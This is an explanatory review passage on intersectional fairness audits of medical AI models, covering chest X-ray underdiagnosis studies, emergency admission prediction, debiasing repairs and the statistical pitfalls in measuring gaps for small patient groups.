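Chest X-ray models have had more intersectional audits than most, partly because hospitals have released very large image sets. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three public collections totaling 707,626 images. They measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with disease whom the model labels "no finding".

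In the collection that recorded race and insurance, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance program for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in more than one of these groups. For example, Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women. But the smallest combined groups did not consistently have the worst rates, and in one collection men had a higher rate than women.

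The study's confidence intervals leave out an important source of error, which is the chance involved in which patients were in the test set. The researchers trained each model five times from different random starting points, tested all five versions on the same patients, and based the intervals only on how much the results varied between versions. If a group had 30 sick patients and each of the five versions missed nine of them, the interval for the miss rate would have no width, although the sampling error is about ±0.16. The researchers excluded groups with 15 or fewer members, but this removes only the groups where the problem is worst.

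The groups with more underdiagnosis also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as a sign that the models wrongly label these patients healthy, rather than just being less accurate for them. However, a well-calibrated model with one threshold for all patients produces the same pattern when a group has less disease, and the youngest patients had far less. A "no finding" result was more often correct for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones. The researchers argue that a higher rate of missed disease is still a disadvantage, whatever its cause.

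*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer kind of model, trained on X-rays and their written reports without disease labels. On 666 images from Stanford, the model matched or outperformed three radiologists overall, but its rate of missed disease varied more between demographic groups than theirs did, especially between Black women and White men (p < 10⁻²⁰⁰ for one condition).

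The reported p-value is too small to come from a test on so few patients. Black patients supplied about 5% of the full Stanford collection, which suggests that the test set has about 36 images of Black men and women combined, and only the images from those with the condition count. The p-value probably comes from comparing bootstrap resamples, and analysts can make it as small as they like by drawing more resamples.

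A second result has a similar problem. For the 102 X-rays showing multiple nodules, Yang and colleagues report a gap of 24.1 percentage points between women and men, with an interval of 22.5 to 26.0. If half the images were of women and the model missed 20% in one sex and 44% in the other, the margin would be about ±17 points, not ±2. Their largest comparisons are more convincing. In a Boston collection, the underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 points between women over 80 (29,209 images) and women aged 18 to 40 (25,350 images).

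Later work handles some of these problems better. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) calculates intervals for underdiagnosis gaps by resampling whole patients instead of single images. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models to find where the gaps arise. In the Boston data, FPRs differed significantly by race in 107 models, but AUCs did so in none. Comparing only patients from the same hospital with similar ages and X-ray views left the FPR gap significant in 88 models. As in Sutariya and Petersen's chest X-ray study, the gap seems to arise at the shared threshold. Sensitivity did not differ significantly by race in either of the hospitals tested separately, though the tests could have missed small differences.

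Some audits find disparities by race and by sex but no significant interaction between the two. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* found that mentioning a patient's race and sex changed how general-purpose AI models assessed dental X-rays, but the effect of race did not differ significantly between men and women in any model (lowest p = 0.053). The study measured changes in the models' recommendations across 25,380 assessments, but not missed disease.

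### Emergency admissions at two hospitals

In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (2025), Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues tested whether repairs work better when they target combined groups. Their models predict early in an emergency visit whether doctors will admit the patient, so that staff can start looking for a bed. The study used data from 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and 22,222 to Boston Children's Hospital.

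The researchers tried two repairs. The first, multicalibration, adjusts the predictions of a finished model. It sorts each group's patients into bands of predicted risk and changes the predictions until the average in each band is within 0.01 of the band's observed admission rate. The second trains the model for both high overall accuracy and a low false negative rate in the group where that rate is highest. They ran each repair once with groups defined by single attributes and once with groups defined by combinations of race, ethnicity and gender. The table shows averages across the combined groups.

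| | No repair | Single attributes | Combined groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, Beth Israel | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, Children's | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| False negative rate, Beth Israel | 0.142 | 0.132 | 0.125 |

Using combined groups reduced calibration error by a further 11.1% of the original error at Beth Israel and 5.7% at Children's. The published further reduction in false negatives is 4.5%, which appears to be based on the total reduction of 11.3% given in the discussion. The results section gives a total of 11.9%, which would make the further reduction 5.1%. With either figure, the false negative rate fell by about 0.007, or seven fewer missed admissions per 1,000. At Children's, the repair for combined groups lowered the rate from 0.108 to 0.102.

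AUC changed by at most 0.01. At Children's, the false negative repair lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many flags are correct, from 0.67 to 0.64. The results don't include false positive rates, but the repair probably raised them, because a model that misses fewer patients without ranking them better usually flags more people who don't need a bed.

### How certain the gains are for the smallest groups

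The smallest group at Beth Israel was American Indian and Alaska Native men, with 170 visits and 82 admissions, about 41 of them in each test, which used half of the data. Targeting combined groups instead of single attributes lowered the men's false negative rate from 0.218 to 0.206, a difference of about half a patient per test. At Children's, the equivalent non-Hispanic group had 19 visits and 10 admissions, with five admissions in the test set. Its false negative rate fell from 0.134 (interval 0 to 0.32) to 0.103 (interval 0 to 0.29), a difference of about one-sixth of a patient.

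Both changes have a p-value of 0.02, but the counts are too small to support them that strongly. Lett and colleagues split the same visits at random 100 times, retrained the models each time, and tested whether one repair usually beat the other. A low p-value therefore shows that the result is stable across random splits of these visits, but not that it would hold for the next 170 visits, because all 100 splits reuse the same few men. With 41 new admissions, the sampling error in the men's false negative rate would be about ±0.12, ten times the improvement.

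To save computing time, the researchers also trained the false negative repair on only 10% of the Beth Israel data. A sample of that size would include about 17 visits by American Indian and Alaska Native men, eight of which led to admission. Any benefit to these men probably came from patterns they share with other patients.

Multicalibration has a setting for the smallest group it will adjust. When Lett and colleagues set this minimum size very low and required very accurate calibration, it corrected predictions for small groups in the training data, but the improvement did not fully carry over to the test data.

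The gains are more believable in larger groups. Among Black women, who made 27,486 visits, calibration error fell from 0.102 to 0.089. The researchers report a significant further drop in false negatives for four groups, but Black women are not one of them. The predicted outcome, admission, may also be unfair. Doctors admitted 14% of Black patients and 39% of White patients, and if some of that difference reflects undertreatment, a model that predicts admissions perfectly will repeat it.

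### What each repair costs other patients

| Repair | Main benefit | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting more data | Better predictions for the group | Time and money, and a delay if the model stays out of use |
| Recalibration | Predicted risks that match outcomes | More false alarms where risks go up, more missed disease where they go down |
| Group-specific thresholds | Fewer missed cases in the chosen group | More false alarms in that group, and fewer places for others if capacity is limited |
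| Training that penalizes the worst group | Smaller gaps without using group membership in the clinic | Less accurate predictions for some or all groups |

More data is the best option when predictions are poor for one group, because it doesn't require making them worse for anyone else. When real patient data is scarce, developers can try synthetic data. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) generated 565,154 synthetic chest X-rays, balanced by sex and race, and trained a model on these before training it on 66,000 real ones. Compared with a model trained only on the real X-rays, its underdiagnosis gap was 19.3% smaller and its AUC was higher in all five test collections, rising from 0.772 to 0.798 in the Boston one. Mixing real and synthetic images during training did not raise the AUC in the Boston collection.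 Training is a better use of synthetic data than auditing, because the model can still be tested on real images, as it was here. None of the four training methods they compared used an unbalanced synthetic set, so the gain may come from the extra images rather than the balance.

Recalibration is usually the first repair to try when a model's predicted risks are too low or too high for one group, but it can still increase missed disease. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compared emergency admission models with and without race as an input. Both were generally well calibrated and had the same overall accuracy, 0.7675. But adding race lowered the true positive rate from 0.54 to 0.43 for Black patients and from 0.49 to 0.39 for Hispanic patients, while the rate for White patients rose slightly but still rounded to 0.65. Fewer Black and Hispanic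 patients received false alarms. A likely reason is that doctors admitted these patients less often, so adding race lowered their predicted risk and moved many of them below the threshold.

Group-specific thresholds can reverse such a change, but they can also cause more false alarms. Suppose a calibrated model has a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.10 for 1,000 Black women, 100 of whom are sick. Lowering their threshold from 20% to 12% raises the TPR to 0.80 and the FPR to 0.22. The clinic catches 20 more sick women and flags 108 more healthy ones, or 5.4 false alarms for each extra case. A 20% threshold implies that at most four false alarms per extra case are acceptable, so by the clinic's own standard the change does slightly more harm than good. If the clinic can't add appointments, 128 other patients also lose their appointments. The calculation changes if the model underestimates Black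 women's risk, because a lower threshold then corrects the mistake.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues write that equalizing both error rates may require deliberately making worse decisions for some groups, and that each added attribute multiplies the number of thresholds. Thresholds are also unreliable for small groups. Developers typically choose them using a validation set, and the one in the Boston data for *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* had 612 images of White men and two of Asian men.

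Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, changed the training instead. In every batch of 64 images, their method finds the group whose sick patients have the lowest average predicted risk and the group whose healthy patients have the highest. It then penalizes the model if those patients' scores overlap with scores from the opposite class. They measured disparity as:

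1 − ½ × (lowest TPR / highest TPR + lowest FPR / highest FPR)

| | Eye scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity, ordinary training | 0.354 | 0.254 |
| Disparity, best of five other repairs | 0.252 | 0.154 |
| Disparity, worst-group method | 0.226 | 0.127 |
| AUC lost, best of five other repairs | 0.061 | 0.010 |
| AUC lost, worst-group method | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The small loss of AUC is the most impressive result. On the eye scans, the disparity estimates for the two best repairs had standard errors of 0.044 and 0.033, so the difference of 0.026 between them could easily be due to chance. Both of the study's fairness measures are based on ratios between the worst and best groups, so they can improve if results for the best-served group get worse.

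The main limitation for an intersectional audit is that each group was defined by a single attribute, such as women or Black patients. The disparities in the table are averages of separate results for age, race and sex. Kurian and colleagues expect the method to help combined groups too, but these figures don't test that. The method may also respond to random variation. If 3% of the images come from Asian patients, as in the Boston data that Yang and colleagues used, a batch of 64 contains about two such images. SAFER, by contrast, largely ignores gaps that could be due to chance.

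No repair works in every setting. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* cites MEDFAIR, a large comparison of methods for medical images, in which the leading repairs did not consistently outperform ordinary training. Published results can also understate how much repairs reduce accuracy, since only 25% of the records in the October 2026 review reported both a repair's effect and the accuracy lost.

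### Testing the repair on new patients

A group that looks worst in one audit will usually look better in the next, even if nobody changes the model. Suppose a model has a true TPR of 0.80 in each of eight groups, and the audit includes 50 sick patients per group. By chance, the lowest observed TPR will be about 0.72 on average. If the hospital tests that group again with 50 new sick patients, its TPR will average 0.80, so a repair that did nothing would appear to have raised TPR by about eight percentage points.

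This is regression to the mean. The group came last partly by chance, and that chance error doesn't carry over to new patients. This also happens when some of the disparity is real. If the true TPRs have a standard deviation of 0.05 across groups, a group that measures 0.15 below average will be only about 0.07 below it on a retest.

The max-min gap can hide this because, if recalculated from all eight groups on the new data, it will again average 0.16, usually between different groups. Only the gap between the two groups chosen in the first audit shrinks to zero on average. An auditor should therefore name the groups before the retest and measure the gap between those same groups.

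The best way to check a repair is to run the old and repaired models on the same new patients, so that any change due to chance benefits both equally. Lett and colleagues compared their repairs on shared test sets, so regression to the mean doesn't explain the gains they found.

Suppose a group has 50 new sick patients, and the old model catches 39 while the repaired one catches 42. The repaired model catches five patients the old one missed but misses two the old one caught. The models differ only on those seven patients. If they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur about 45% of the time, so the hospital can't yet conclude that the repair worked.

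Auditors should test a repair on new patients from later dates or another hospital, and developers must not use those patients' data to tune it. Auditors should also compare the original and repaired models in every group besides the one the repair was meant to help, including their false positive rates, since the repair may have moved errors to those groups. Few researchers check whether improvements last. The October 2026 review found monitoring over time or after deployment in only seven of its 87 records.
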